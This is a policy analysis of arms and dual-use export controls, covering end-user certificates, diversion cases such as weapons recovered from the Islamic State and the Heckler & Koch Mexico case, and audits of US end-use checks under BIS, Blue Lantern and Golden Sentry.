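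Exporting states may not even make the phone call. The Small Arms Survey reviewed the ten leading exporters of small arms at the time: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all had the laws they needed, but these laws left much to individual officials, who could often decide whether to ask for a certificate or a re-export clause at all. Belgium, for example, required embassy checks and re-export clauses in principle but made exceptions case by case. Only Belgium and Italy required proof of delivery for every small-arms export, and only the United Kingdom and the United States reported any monitoring after delivery.

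With rare exceptions, the ten governments told the researchers nothing about how they applied their rules. The Survey concluded that it could not tell whether they systematically verified certificates before export. This does not show that they failed to do so, although the Polish approval of the Yemeni certificate suggests that at least one other exporter was careless.

### Better forms

Two years later, Bromley and Griffiths (2010) examined actual documents in *End-User Certificates*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A certificate attributed to Equatorial Guinea's security ministry did not name the exporter, so several brokers in several countries could have used it. One attributed to Chad had no government seal, and its number was left blank. A third, attributed to Tanzania, contained nearly everything that the guidelines recommend, but a broker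 it did not name used it to apply for a license, and the exporting state's law did not forbid this.

European certificates have failed too. In 2005 a Swiss import certificate helped secure permission for a large arms export from Bosnia, including 30,000 assault rifles. Only 4,272 of the rifles, and perhaps 2,273 machine guns, reached Switzerland. The other arms exported on this certificate went to Iraqi government forces. Swiss law required the importer to prove by a deadline that the goods had arrived or to return the certificate, but the broker canceled his import license only after the deadline and the last shipment to Iraq. He said someone else had used his papers without his knowledge. The Swiss authorities opened an investigation in late 2007.

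Bromley and Griffiths recommended several remedies:

- Governments in each region should exchange sample certificates, with the names of the issuing ministries and contact details for their officials.
- The exchanges should include states in Africa, the Americas and Asia whose certificates had caused problems, and should cover import papers and companies' own certificates.
- Importers should report regularly on how they use their import licenses, and the authorities should inspect them.
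- A UN group of experts should propose better global standards.

The first of these had begun in Europe. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had exchanged sample certificates. Sweden had gone further by printing its own certificates on banknote paper. The foreign buyer had to complete the certificate, and the Swedish embassy then sent it back to Sweden.

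In a 2008 Security Council debate, the United States was skeptical of a standard form, warning that illicit brokers could forge certificates and arguing that countries needed inspections before and after shipment. The forgery objection is sound for the form, since a published template shows forgers what to copy. It is weaker against an exchange of contact details, because a forger cannot control what the real official says on the phone. Neither a standard form nor an exchange of contact details would have stopped the US Army's own certificates a few years later.

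Much of the 2010 agenda was still unresolved in 2025. Domit and colleagues report that in 2019 Conflict Armament Research analyzed 75 end-use documents from its archive. Fifteen countries had supplied the documents in reply to questions about diverted arms.

| Feature of the document | Number out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Clearly names the exporting company | 35 |
| Gives the exporter's complete address | 14 |
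| Has a clear contract or order number | Fewer than half |
| Has its own reference number | Slightly more than half |
| Contains a clause against re-export | Almost all, in 19 different wordings |

Some documents named the end user only as "government". Two that the same authority issued five years apart had the same reference number, probably because of poor record-keeping. In a separate case from 2016, a European state licensed an ammunition export even though the broker's name was blacked out on the certificate. The ammunition ended up with an armed group in Sudan.

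These defects are serious, but all 75 documents concern diverted arms. Without a similar sample for arms that were not diverted, we cannot tell whether incomplete certificates fail more often than complete ones. Almost all the documents contain a re-export clause, but for the same reason this does not prove that such clauses are useless. The sample does show that licensing officials accepted documents without the information needed for a proper check.

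The study also covered the 70 public reports in which members of the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on the international arms trade, describe their controls. At least 61 members mentioned using end-use documents, but few specified what the documents must contain. Domit and colleagues propose a voluntary common template, guidance for importing states on issuing certificates, and a secure list of the officials in each country who may sign and certify them. COCOM's file of Yugoslav signatures served the same purpose as this list.

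The European Union has done the most to standardize end-user certificates. In 2010 its members had a guide that recommended what a certificate should contain, but no common standard for import licenses or import certificates. In January 2021 the Council of the EU adopted a decision that set common features for end-user certificates for small arms, light weapons and their ammunition, including the information they should contain and the promises that member states should seek from end users. Domit and colleagues explain that the aims were to reduce diversion, make the requirements clearer for industry and have companies compete under the same rules. A trafficker with a vague certificate should now find it harder to find a member state that will accept it.

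Even with a common list of contents, certificates depend on officials to check them and signatories to tell the truth. The EU's arms export rules, as revised in April 2025, reflect this. A license generally requires a thoroughly checked certificate or some other official authorization from the destination country, and member states may also require the end user to agree to specific verification measures.

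### Weapons recovered from the Islamic State

The best evidence about certificates that were in good order comes from Iraq and Syria. Between July 2014 and November 2017, teams from Conflict Armament Research spent 111 days examining arms that Iraqi and Kurdish forces had taken from the Islamic State. They recorded 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition, photographed the factory marks, and logged where each item came from. They sent the serial or lot numbers of selected items to the governments of the producing countries and asked who had bought the items. Governments that replied in full named the buyer and the date of export, and described the certificate behind the license.

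By mid-November 2017 the group had 67 replies. In 42, the first buyer was the Iraqi government, and the investigators presume that the Islamic State captured most of these weapons in battle. Many of the other traces led to the United States and Saudi Arabia, which had bought Soviet-type arms in Eastern Europe and apparently passed them to Syrian opposition groups without asking the sellers.

The investigators describe 12 American cases. In at least six, the US Army had signed a certificate that barred re-export. In December 2014, for instance, Romania delivered 9,252 anti-armor rockets under such a certificate. In June 2016 the Islamic State captured a crate of rockets with the same lot number from the New Syrian Army, a rebel force that the United States had armed and trained. The Islamic State was able to capture the crate there because the United States had broken its promise to Romania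 by passing the rockets to the rebels. Rockets from the same lot also turned up near Fallujah, in Tal Afar and in Mosul.

Every Saudi purchase that the group traced to Bulgaria came with a promise not to re-export the weapons. One certificate, from July 2014, reserved the rockets for the Royal Saudi Land Forces and ruled out lending or renting them, as well as re-exporting them without written permission. Bulgaria shipped them that December, and by February 2016 Iraqi police had taken one from the Islamic State in Ramadi. This wording was too clear for Saudi Arabia to have plausibly misread it, unlike the vaguer wording that the recipient of the Swiss grenades may have misread.

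Other weapons reached the Islamic State without anyone breaking a promise to the exporter. Romania had sold rifles and rockets to an American company in 2002 and 2003 on the basis of international import certificates. These contained no clause against retransfer, so later holders were free to pass the weapons on. Conflict Armament Research concludes that import certificates do not effectively deter diversion after export.

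The individual traces are strong evidence, because the exporting government confirmed the sale from its own records, and the supplier states regarded the American transfers as diversion where the certificate had a re-export clause. But the traced weapons are not a random sample of exports, so they don't measure how often buyers break their commitments. An armed group already held all of them, so weapons that stayed with their buyers could not appear in the sample. In Syria the teams could work only in the Kurdish-held northeast. They chose to trace items that particularly interested them, and most loose cartridges have no lot number to trace. Even within the Islamic State's arsenal, the 42 replies out of 67 do not give the share that came from Iraqi stocks. The investigators estimate that at least 12% of the recovered weapons did.

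### When the seller is within reach

A government that breaks its promise is unlikely to face penalties in court. The Small Arms Survey notes that most undertakings are declarations of honor, and that often no legal remedy exists unless the promise is also part of the sales contract. The exporting state's main recourse is to refuse future licenses, as Belgian law and German policy provided. A seller in the exporting country is much easier to punish, and the leading example is the German gun maker Heckler & Koch.

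Between 2006 and 2009 the company sold G36 assault rifles to Mexico. Germany's Foreign Office considered some Mexican states problematic as destinations. According to a decision in the case on HRRS, a German criminal law site, company staff supported an application in January 2006 with an end-use declaration drawn up for the purpose. It named only states to which the Foreign Office did not object, although an earlier declaration had included others. The licensing official believed it and approved the export. The company then made new contracts with new declarations that named no states, and the team leader responsible did not tell the German authorities.

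The declarations were official documents, so a call to the issuing office might well have confirmed them, but their content was false and the seller knew it. The Daily Journal reports that 4,219 assault rifles were delivered. Some of the weapons reached four troubled Mexican states, according to NRWZ, a local newspaper from the company's region. DW's *Heckler & Koch fine 'should be used as compensation'* reports that people suspect the rifles were used to murder a group of students in Guerrero, one of the four states.

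In February 2019 the Stuttgart regional court convicted a former sales manager of exporting goods under fraudulently obtained licenses, and a former clerk of helping. They received suspended prison sentences of 22 and 17 months. The court acquitted three other defendants, including two former managers responsible for exports. It also ordered the company to forfeit €3.7 million, the revenue from the sales and not just the profit.

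The main legal question was whether the declarations formed part of the export licenses. If they did, each rifle sent to Guerrero had left Germany without a license, a serious crime under the War Weapons Control Act. *Bankrotterklärung für die deutsche Rüstungsexportkontrolle*, a commentary by the campaign group Öku-Büro, explains that the Stuttgart court ruled that the declarations were not part of the licenses. The license named only Mexico as the destination, and the rifles had gone there. The court could therefore convict only under the Foreign Trade Act, which punishes obtaining a license by deception.

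On March 30, 2021, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected appeals from both the prosecution and the defendants. It agreed that the declarations were not part of licenses under the War Weapons Control Act. According to Jungle World's summary of the ruling, that act does not make it a crime to export under a license obtained with false information. NRWZ reports that the judges left it to the legislature to change this, and that the two employees received milder sentences as a result. *Mexiko-Verfahren* (Himmelheber, 2024) reports that the court confirmed most of the confiscation immediately and the last €690,000 or so in March 2024.

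ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), a statement by a human rights organization, argues that the judgment exposed deadly gaps in German export controls. The criticism is fair, but false declarations still carry risk after the ruling. Two people were convicted of crimes, and the company lost everything it had earned from the deals. The gap is wider when the seller is honest. If Heckler & Koch had believed the declaration and Mexican officials had then sent the rifles to Guerrero, nobody would have deceived the licensing office, and the license would still have covered the export.

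The licensing office could reduce the problem by writing the permitted Mexican states into the license, much as American arms licenses are tied to a specific end user and destination. A German exporter that knowingly shipped rifles for Guerrero would then be exporting without a license, regardless of the declaration. Mexican officials who moved the rifles after delivery would still be beyond the reach of a German court.

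## How often are dual-use exports checked after shipment, and what do the checks find?

Officials can usually find out what a buyer did with a dual-use item only by going to look. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. (The State and Defense Departments monitor exported weapons separately, as the next section explains.)

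BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 17 for every check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that checks rose by 46% between 2013 and 2023, to 1,509, while applications rose by 53%. BIS's annual report gives the number of checks but not their ratings. The public evidence on what the checks find comes mostly from audits by GAO in 2004 and two by the Commerce Department's Inspector General in 2026.

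### From shipping record to rating

Two groups of BIS employees share the work. Export compliance specialists choose the shipments and keep the records, while export control officers, who work at embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. For the milling machine sold to a Singapore distributor, it would go roughly like this:

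1. A specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, picks the machine, and submits the choice to a supervisor for approval.
2. The specialist asks the manufacturer for the license, invoice and shipping papers, and notifies the officer who covers Singapore. The officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.
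3. The officer goes to the site, looks for the machine, collects evidence such as photographs, and writes a trip report that recommends a rating.
4. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case database.
5. A supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check. If the result was bad, the specialist must also take follow-up action.

Where BIS has no officer nearby, it can send a "Sentinel" team of two special agents from the United States.

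| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is complying with the license and US export rules | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion | Put the parties on the Watch List and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the parties on the Watch List and consider them for the Unverified List |

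BIS uses its internal Watch List to screen future license applications. It uses the public Unverified List to warn exporters when officials could not confirm that a company is what it claims to be. An unverified rating is not a finding of diversion. The company may have refused to cooperate or kept the officer out of part of its site, or the officer may have been unable to find the company or determine what happened to the goods. A smuggler with an empty office would get this rating, and an honest firm that had moved might get it too.

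A favorable rating also depends on where the officer went. The Singapore distributor has resold the machine to a factory, so an officer who visits only the distributor will see an invoice and hear an explanation, but won't see the machine.

### What GAO found in 2004

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined exports to 14 "countries of concern", which US agencies suspected of supporting terrorism or spreading weapons of mass destruction. They included China, India, Israel and Russia. In fiscal 2000–2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 dual-use licenses for these countries and completed 428 post-shipment verifications. That equals about 6% of the licenses, though the true share was slightly lower because some checks concerned goods that had needed no license. Most checks involved technologies the department considered especially useful for weapons programs. Officials rated 82% of the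 checks favorable.

Many of these favorable ratings rested on little evidence. In 62 cases, more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. Officials carried out 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and rated 57 of those favorable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. Only one of the cameras was at the office, so the agents took the company's word about how it was using the rest. They rated the check favorable, although such a camera can be used to observe troops as well as power lines. The department conceded that GAO's examples should not have counted as favorable, and wrote that its new guidance would put such checks in another category.

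Officials often did not ask about license conditions either. The department had attached conditions to 99% of the licenses for these countries, such as a ban on military use or a limit on the kind of chip a machine could make. GAO interviewed 25 companies that officials had visited in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and nine said the officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Another 13 knew that conditions existed but had no document listing them, and one Indian company produced its sales contract when asked for the conditions.

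Here the requirement to pass conditions down had failed at the first step. The exporter was supposed to tell its customer about the conditions, but not necessarily in writing, and the customer was not always the user. A company can't be expected to follow or pass on a restriction it has never seen. The department agreed to start requiring written notice.

Even agents who asked about the conditions might not have been able to judge the answers. More than three-quarters of the 26 agents who replied to GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications, lasers and several other fields that together accounted for 89% of the checks. Inspectors who prepared could verify compliance. In February 2003, for example, government engineers spent a day studying semiconductor manufacturing tools, then examined exported equipment in China and established that the company had complied with its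 license.

A second weakness was that access depended on the host government. Russia and Hong Kong generally allowed visits, India had refused some until 2003, and China limited the number each year.

The third weakness was that the results had little influence on later decisions. The department put 53 companies on its Watch List after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, but a listed company could still receive a license. A senior official told GAO that an unfavorable check was only the opinion of two individuals, whereas a licensing decision was the agreed position of several agencies. Other officials said that no closed enforcement case had started from a verification. The department did cite one license it had recently denied because a check found the buyer illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China.

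It also objected that GAO expected too much of the checks, since a verification is valid only for the day of the visit. This is correct, but it means that even a flawless inspection would do little to test the promise not to transfer the goods onward.

### China and Hong Kong

In June 2026 the Inspector General published a study of verifications that BIS had approved for exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives these totals:

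| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 million | 14,600 |

The auditors put the share of exports checked at less than 1%, but it was far lower, peaking at 0.0125% in 2023.

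The comparison is also unfair to BIS because it counts many exports that don't need checking. Replying to the Inspector General's other audit, on Russia and Belarus, BIS objected that the vast majority of American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, do not justify a security check. The point about jurisdiction is doubtful, since BIS rules cover nearly all ordinary commercial goods that leave the United States. But most of those goods need no license, and BIS is right that farm products don't justify a check. A better denominator would be the number of sensitive shipments, which the audit does not give. The table therefore shows that checks are rare, but not what share of the dangerous exports BIS missed.

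More seriously, 99 of the 642 verifications that BIS had chosen to make were still open in the database months or years later, and in 23 of these cases nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million. The public version of the audit blacks out what they were but describes them as items of concern for reasons such as national security, weapons of mass destruction or military end users.

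For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not finished rating the result and sending it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this if the result is favorable and five if it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight that had been open for at least two years.

Because of these delays, the specialist had not put the Chinese parties on the Watch List in 13 cases with an unfavorable or unverified result, so their next license applications did not get the extra screening they should have. In five cases the specialist had not opened an investigative lead. BIS corrected the omissions after the auditors pointed them out. It also flagged the end users in the 23 missing visits for additional scrutiny.

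BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the audit. The database cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open each record to see its status. BIS has no plans to add alerts, because it intends to replace its information systems.

In its reply of May 8, 2026, BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which were to monitor each verification from approval to closure and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It rejected the overall finding that its enforcement for China was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors answered that checks are the main way BIS verifies that buyers have not diverted exported goods. BIS is right that a study of paperwork on 642 checks cannot show how well it enforces the law in general. But it's hard to call the inspection program adequate when BIS forgot 23 approved visits,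 especially with so few to track.

The audit does not break the 642 verifications down by rating, so it cannot answer how often buyers in China had kept their promises.

### Russia and Belarus

The audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus does give ratings. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS adopted a policy of denying licenses for sensitive exports to both countries. Its specialists therefore concentrated on goods that might reach them by transshipment, which means that a check "related to Russia" was often a visit to a company somewhere else. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 such checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, out of 2,988 worldwide:

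| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS rated 80% of the checks favorable, 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified. In its reply it combined the last two groups and argued that a "non-favorable" share of almost 20% demonstrated the effectiveness of its checks. (The auditors' summary of the reply wrongly turns this into nearly 20% "unfavorable", which would more than triple the number of apparent violations.)

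The checks found some violations and some companies that officials could not trust, but it is unclear whether a 20% share is a good result. Specialists chose these shipments because they looked suspicious, so the share does not measure how common violations are among exports in general. It might be high because the specialists chose well, or because diversion was so common that almost any choice would have turned up problems. To separate these explanations, BIS would need to check some shipments at random and compare the results. The share in GAO's study was 18%, although the countries, goods and categories were different.

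The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who choose the checks and found little to inspire confidence in the targeting. BIS issues an annual document defining high-risk transactions, but most of the specialists did not say they used it, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Some looked into the history of the companies involved, and others did not mention doing so consistently. None had carried out a risk assessment for the region they covered, and they kept no record of the analysis behind their choices.

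The specialists also had poor tools. They went through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export systems, so experienced colleagues gave them spreadsheets to read. An experienced specialist may still recognize a suspicious shipment better than a formula would, but BIS kept no record of the specialists' reasoning, so neither it nor the auditors could find out whose methods worked.

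The records of the visits were incomplete. The auditors reviewed all 132 checks with bad ratings and 25 of the 544 with favorable ones. For 111 of these 157 checks, the database lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had sometimes decided the final rating without seeing photographs or other evidence that the officer had collected. Because the auditors reviewed so few favorable checks, and chose them by judgment rather than at random, we cannot tell from their review how many of the favorable ratings were correct.

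Follow-up was uneven:

- Of the 38 unfavorable checks, seven had no investigative lead.
- Of the 94 unverified checks, 26 led to a timely entry on the Watch List. Specialists made another 53 entries at least two months late, and 23 of those came more than a year after the check had closed. The slowest took 706 days.
- In the remaining 15 cases they made no entry.
- Only eight of the 94 resulted in a place on the public Unverified List, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in 19 others.

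One of those 19 involved a company, supposedly the ultimate consignee in Hong Kong, that had not answered the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. An exporter who checked the list before selling to the company would have found no warning.

The Inspector General also planned to examine whether BIS prosecuted violations properly. BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period but had closed only seven, too few to judge, so the auditors dropped that part of the study. Cases generally take four or five years, so the low number is not in itself a sign of failure. Some of the 290 cases may not have begun with a check. According to the auditors, BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks contribute to compliance.

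An Inspector General's audit in 2020 had already found that specialists used different methods to choose checks and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in 2026, including written procedures, training and closer supervision of follow-up. It declined to commission a cost study of automated targeting tools because it was already working on them, and the auditors were satisfied with that. BIS and the auditors disagreed over a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments BIS should check. BIS replied that an "arbitrary number" would lead officers to rush their visits. That is a sensible objection to a quota, but the auditors had asked for an estimate of how many checks are needed, and BIS already sets yearly targets for checks in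 its performance plan.

### The odds of a visit

A simple calculation shows why the number of checks matters, and why the way BIS chooses them matters even more. Suppose that BIS picks a share *s* of shipments at random. A single shipment then escapes a check with probability 1 − *s*. If a buyer diverts *k* shipments, all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance that BIS checks at least one is

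1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

The table uses two shares from the audits, 0.0097% for exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024 and 6% for licenses in GAO's study.

| Share checked | Shipments diverted | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0097% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.0097% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0097% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 6% | 1 | 6% |
| 6% | 10 | 46% |
| 6% | 50 | 95% |

At the lower share, a buyer could divert about 7,100 shipments before the chance of a check reached one half. At the higher share, the buyer could divert only 12. The gap comes mainly from the denominators, because the lower figure is a share of all exports and the higher one a share of licenses for sensitive goods. It does not mean that BIS checked far more in 2002 than in 2024. A buyer of ordinary electronics faces something like the lower share, while a buyer who needs a license for every purchase faces something closer to the higher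 one.

Real checks differ from this model in two ways. First, BIS targets its checks, so a diverted shipment should be more likely to attract one than an innocent shipment. If targeting made a check on a diverted shipment 100 times as likely as under random selection, the chance of checking a buyer who diverts 100 shipments to China at least once would rise from 1% to 62%. Second, a check may miss the diversion. The officer may not see the item, or the buyer may stage the visit, as prosecutors allege in an AI server case discussed later. If half of all checks on diverted shipments ended in a favorable rating, the 62% chance of a check would become a 39% chance of detection.

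Nobody has published an estimate of either factor. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and specialists who keep no record of their methods cannot say whether they do better or worse than that. This lack of evidence is the main reason the low percentages in the audits do not prove that the checks are useless, and BIS cannot show that they work.

A modest number of random checks would help. If BIS visited the buyers in 200 randomly chosen licensed shipments and found all the goods in place, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such shipments had gone missing by the time of a visit. It could then compare the results of its targeted checks with that baseline. This would take 200 visits to companies that nobody suspects, more than a tenth of the checks BIS now makes in a year.

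The calculation also leaves out deterrence. GAO acknowledged that the existence of checks may discourage some buyers, who do not know the odds of being checked and may overestimate them. Checks would probably deter buyers less if they had studied the published figures.

### More officers

BIS attributes much of the problem to understaffing. During the period of the Russia audit, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. In June 2025 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to fund an increase from 12 officers to 30, as reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress raised the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget by $44 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports more funding.

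The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) described enforcement staff as overburdened and asked to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The whole enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a separate proposal by House Democrat Kamlager-Dove (2026), would require the Commerce Department to station at least 30 export control officers abroad.

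An expansion on this scale could meaningfully raise the odds of checking a buyer who diverts goods. In fiscal 2025, officers carried out about 88% of the 1,840 checks, or around 140 each. At that pace, 65 officials would make roughly 9,000 visits a year. If all those visits were in China and Hong Kong, they would cover about 0.5% of exports there, and even random selection would give a 40% chance of checking a buyer who diverted 100 shipments. In practice, the officials would also have to cover the rest of the world, and China might not admit so many.

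Most of the failures that the Inspector General described were in office work, so more visits alone would not fix them. Officers had generally made their visits and written their reports, but the results then waited for specialists and supervisors to act on them. If the number of visits increased fivefold with the same database, the backlog would probably grow. The budget request includes some help with the backlog. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* lists 57 new staff for enforcement leads and prosecution alongside the 40 additional officers abroad.

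It is less clear how BIS arrived at these numbers. GAO found in 2025 that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last fully assessed its workload in 2016. BIS agreed to develop a plan. Without an estimate of how many checks it needs, though, it can't really show whether 65 officials would be enough or too many.

The value of a bad rating also depends on what BIS does to the company afterwards. Kessler pointed out that total penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the settlements he named were with large manufacturers, such as Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which have assets in the United States. A Hong Kong trading company with an empty office has more to fear from the Entity List than from fines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of the administration, wrote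 in a letter of July 29, 2026, that BIS had added no one to that list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

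## What does monitoring of exported weapons find, and what follows a breach?

The United States monitors exported weapons through two programs, depending on who supplies them. If an American company sells a radar abroad under a State Department license, the State Department may check the deal through Blue Lantern, which mostly examines buyers. If the American government sells or donates the radar to another government, the Defense Department monitors it through Golden Sentry, which mostly counts weapons. The Arms Export Control Act requires monitoring that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients keep their promises about use, transfer and security.

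### Blue Lantern

The State Department selects deals for Blue Lantern checks based on warning flags, referrals from other officials, or matches with its watch list, which held about 295,000 names in fiscal 2025. GAO described the procedure in 2023. Officials in Washington send a cable to the US embassy in the buyer's country, and embassy staff make inquiries, often by writing to the host government or the company. The department recommends a visit, especially if it hasn't dealt with the company before, but does not require one. The embassy reports back, and officials in Washington close the case as favorable or unfavorable. They can close it as "no action" if logistical problems prevented the check.

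In fiscal 2021 the department began 281 checks, equal to about 1.5% of that year's 19,125 authorizations and requests. In fiscal 2025 it began more than 390. The table gives results for five recent years. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized them from the department's annual reports in *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* for 2020 and 2021, *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* for 2022, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* for 2024 and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* for 2025.

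| Fiscal year | Checks closed | Unfavorable | Refusal to cooperate | Unreliable party or derogatory information | Unauthorized re-export or retransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 181 | 24% | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 2021 | 256 | 30% | 29 | 47 | 4 |
| 2022 | 226 | 30% | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 341 | 36% | 32 | 27 | 4 |
| 2025 | More than 350 | 27% | 55 | 29 | Not among the causes listed |

The last three columns show how often each cause was recorded. Officials can evidently record more than one cause for a single check, since the causes listed for 2025 add up to more than the number of unfavorable cases. Other causes that year included the embassy being unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods (20 cases), its being unable to confirm that the foreign party existed (nine), and insecure storage (five).

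An unfavorable result seldom means somebody diverted a weapon. Over the four years with full figures, the department closed 1,004 checks and recorded 13 unauthorized re-exports or retransfers (1.3%). It documented no actual or potential diversion in 2021 or 2022, though it found seven unauthorized transfers in those years. Presumably those weapons went without its permission to recipients it did not consider dangerous.

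Many of the checks also take place before the department issues a license, when the buyer has received nothing and so can't have misused it. An unfavorable result at that stage means the embassy could not confirm the buyer's story or did not like what it found, and the department can then refuse the license. These checks are useful for screening buyers, but they don't show how buyers behave after delivery. The published totals combine checks made before licensing with those made after shipment, so nobody outside the department can work out how often the later checks find a problem.

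National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020* explains that the State Department counts findings it cannot verify as unfavorable. The department's 27% unfavorable rate should therefore be compared with the 20% of Russia-related checks that the Commerce Department's BIS rated unfavorable or unverified, not with the 6% BIS rated unfavorable. Both agencies' figures come from transactions that looked suspicious, not from a random sample.

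The law firm's 2025 headline about "compliance improvements" rests on the fall in the unfavorable share from 36% to 27%. But refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55 and featured in more than half of that year's unfavorable cases. A company that refuses may be hiding something, or may not want to open its books to a foreign embassy. Either way, more buyers withheld information from officials than the year before, so the lower unfavorable share is weak evidence of better compliance. The regional figures are even less informative. The unfavorable share for South and Central Asia tripled to 50% in 2025, but the region had accounted for only 2% of the checks begun in 2024, or about six.

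After most unfavorable results, the department denies or returns the application, removes a party from the license, or updates its watch list. The newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports that officials referred seven of the 67 unfavorable cases in 2022 to the department's compliance office.

### Firearms and the people who promote them

In March 2020 the State Department transferred control of most commercial exports of non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms to the Commerce Department. In February 2025 GAO compared the three fiscal years before the transfer with 2021–2023 and found that exports had grown by 7% in value, to $1.03 billion. Sales to resellers drove the increase, particularly in countries where the two departments saw a high risk of diversion or misuse.

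End-use checks show least about resellers, because the guns that matter have already left the shop. In one case Commerce identified, an American firearm was diverted from the country named on the license to a neighboring one, where it was used in a political assassination. In October 2023, Commerce paused new licenses for private buyers of certain firearms after finding several such cases.

GAO also found that BIS had no dedicated staff for checks in the regions where diversion of firearms was most likely. BIS sometimes relied instead on the International Trade Administration, a part of the Commerce Department that mainly promotes American exports. A trade officer might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, knowing that a bad result could end the sales. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these duties separate, and GAO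 doubted that BIS could be sure the trade officers were qualified and impartial.

GAO did not show that any trade officer had been lenient with a distributor. But the risk is real, and BIS would struggle to detect it, because an officer can report a favorable check without having looked carefully. The State and Commerce Departments accepted all 12 of GAO's recommendations on firearms, which included filling staffing gaps and addressing the conflict of duties.

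### Golden Sentry

A government that buys weapons from the U.S. government promises to use them only for agreed purposes, not to transfer them without written consent, and to guard them about as well as the United States would. It also agrees to let American officials observe what it does with them, which gives the Golden Sentry program access that a private buyer's end-use statement may not provide.

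The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs the Pentagon's end-use monitoring program, sets out the rules in *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring*. For most equipment, American military staff at the embassy need only record an observation once a quarter, usually while on other business. On one base that GAO's auditors visited, the staff watched mechanics service American helicopters and then filled in the form. Even a casual check like this can reveal a possible breach. One official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the host government had given them to a unit the United States had not approved.

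"Enhanced" monitoring covers items whose loss would do unusual harm, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and night vision devices. It normally works like this:

1. Before delivery, US specialists inspect the place where the buyer will store the weapons. With some exceptions, the weapons may not go to a site that has failed to win approval.
2. DSCA enters the serial number of each item in a database.
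3. Once a year, embassy staff visit the site, go through a security checklist and compare the items with the list of serial numbers.
4. Between visits, the buyer reports any missile it has fired, lost or destroyed, and the staff update the database.
5. If the buyer wants to give the weapons to someone else or scrap them, it first asks the State Department.

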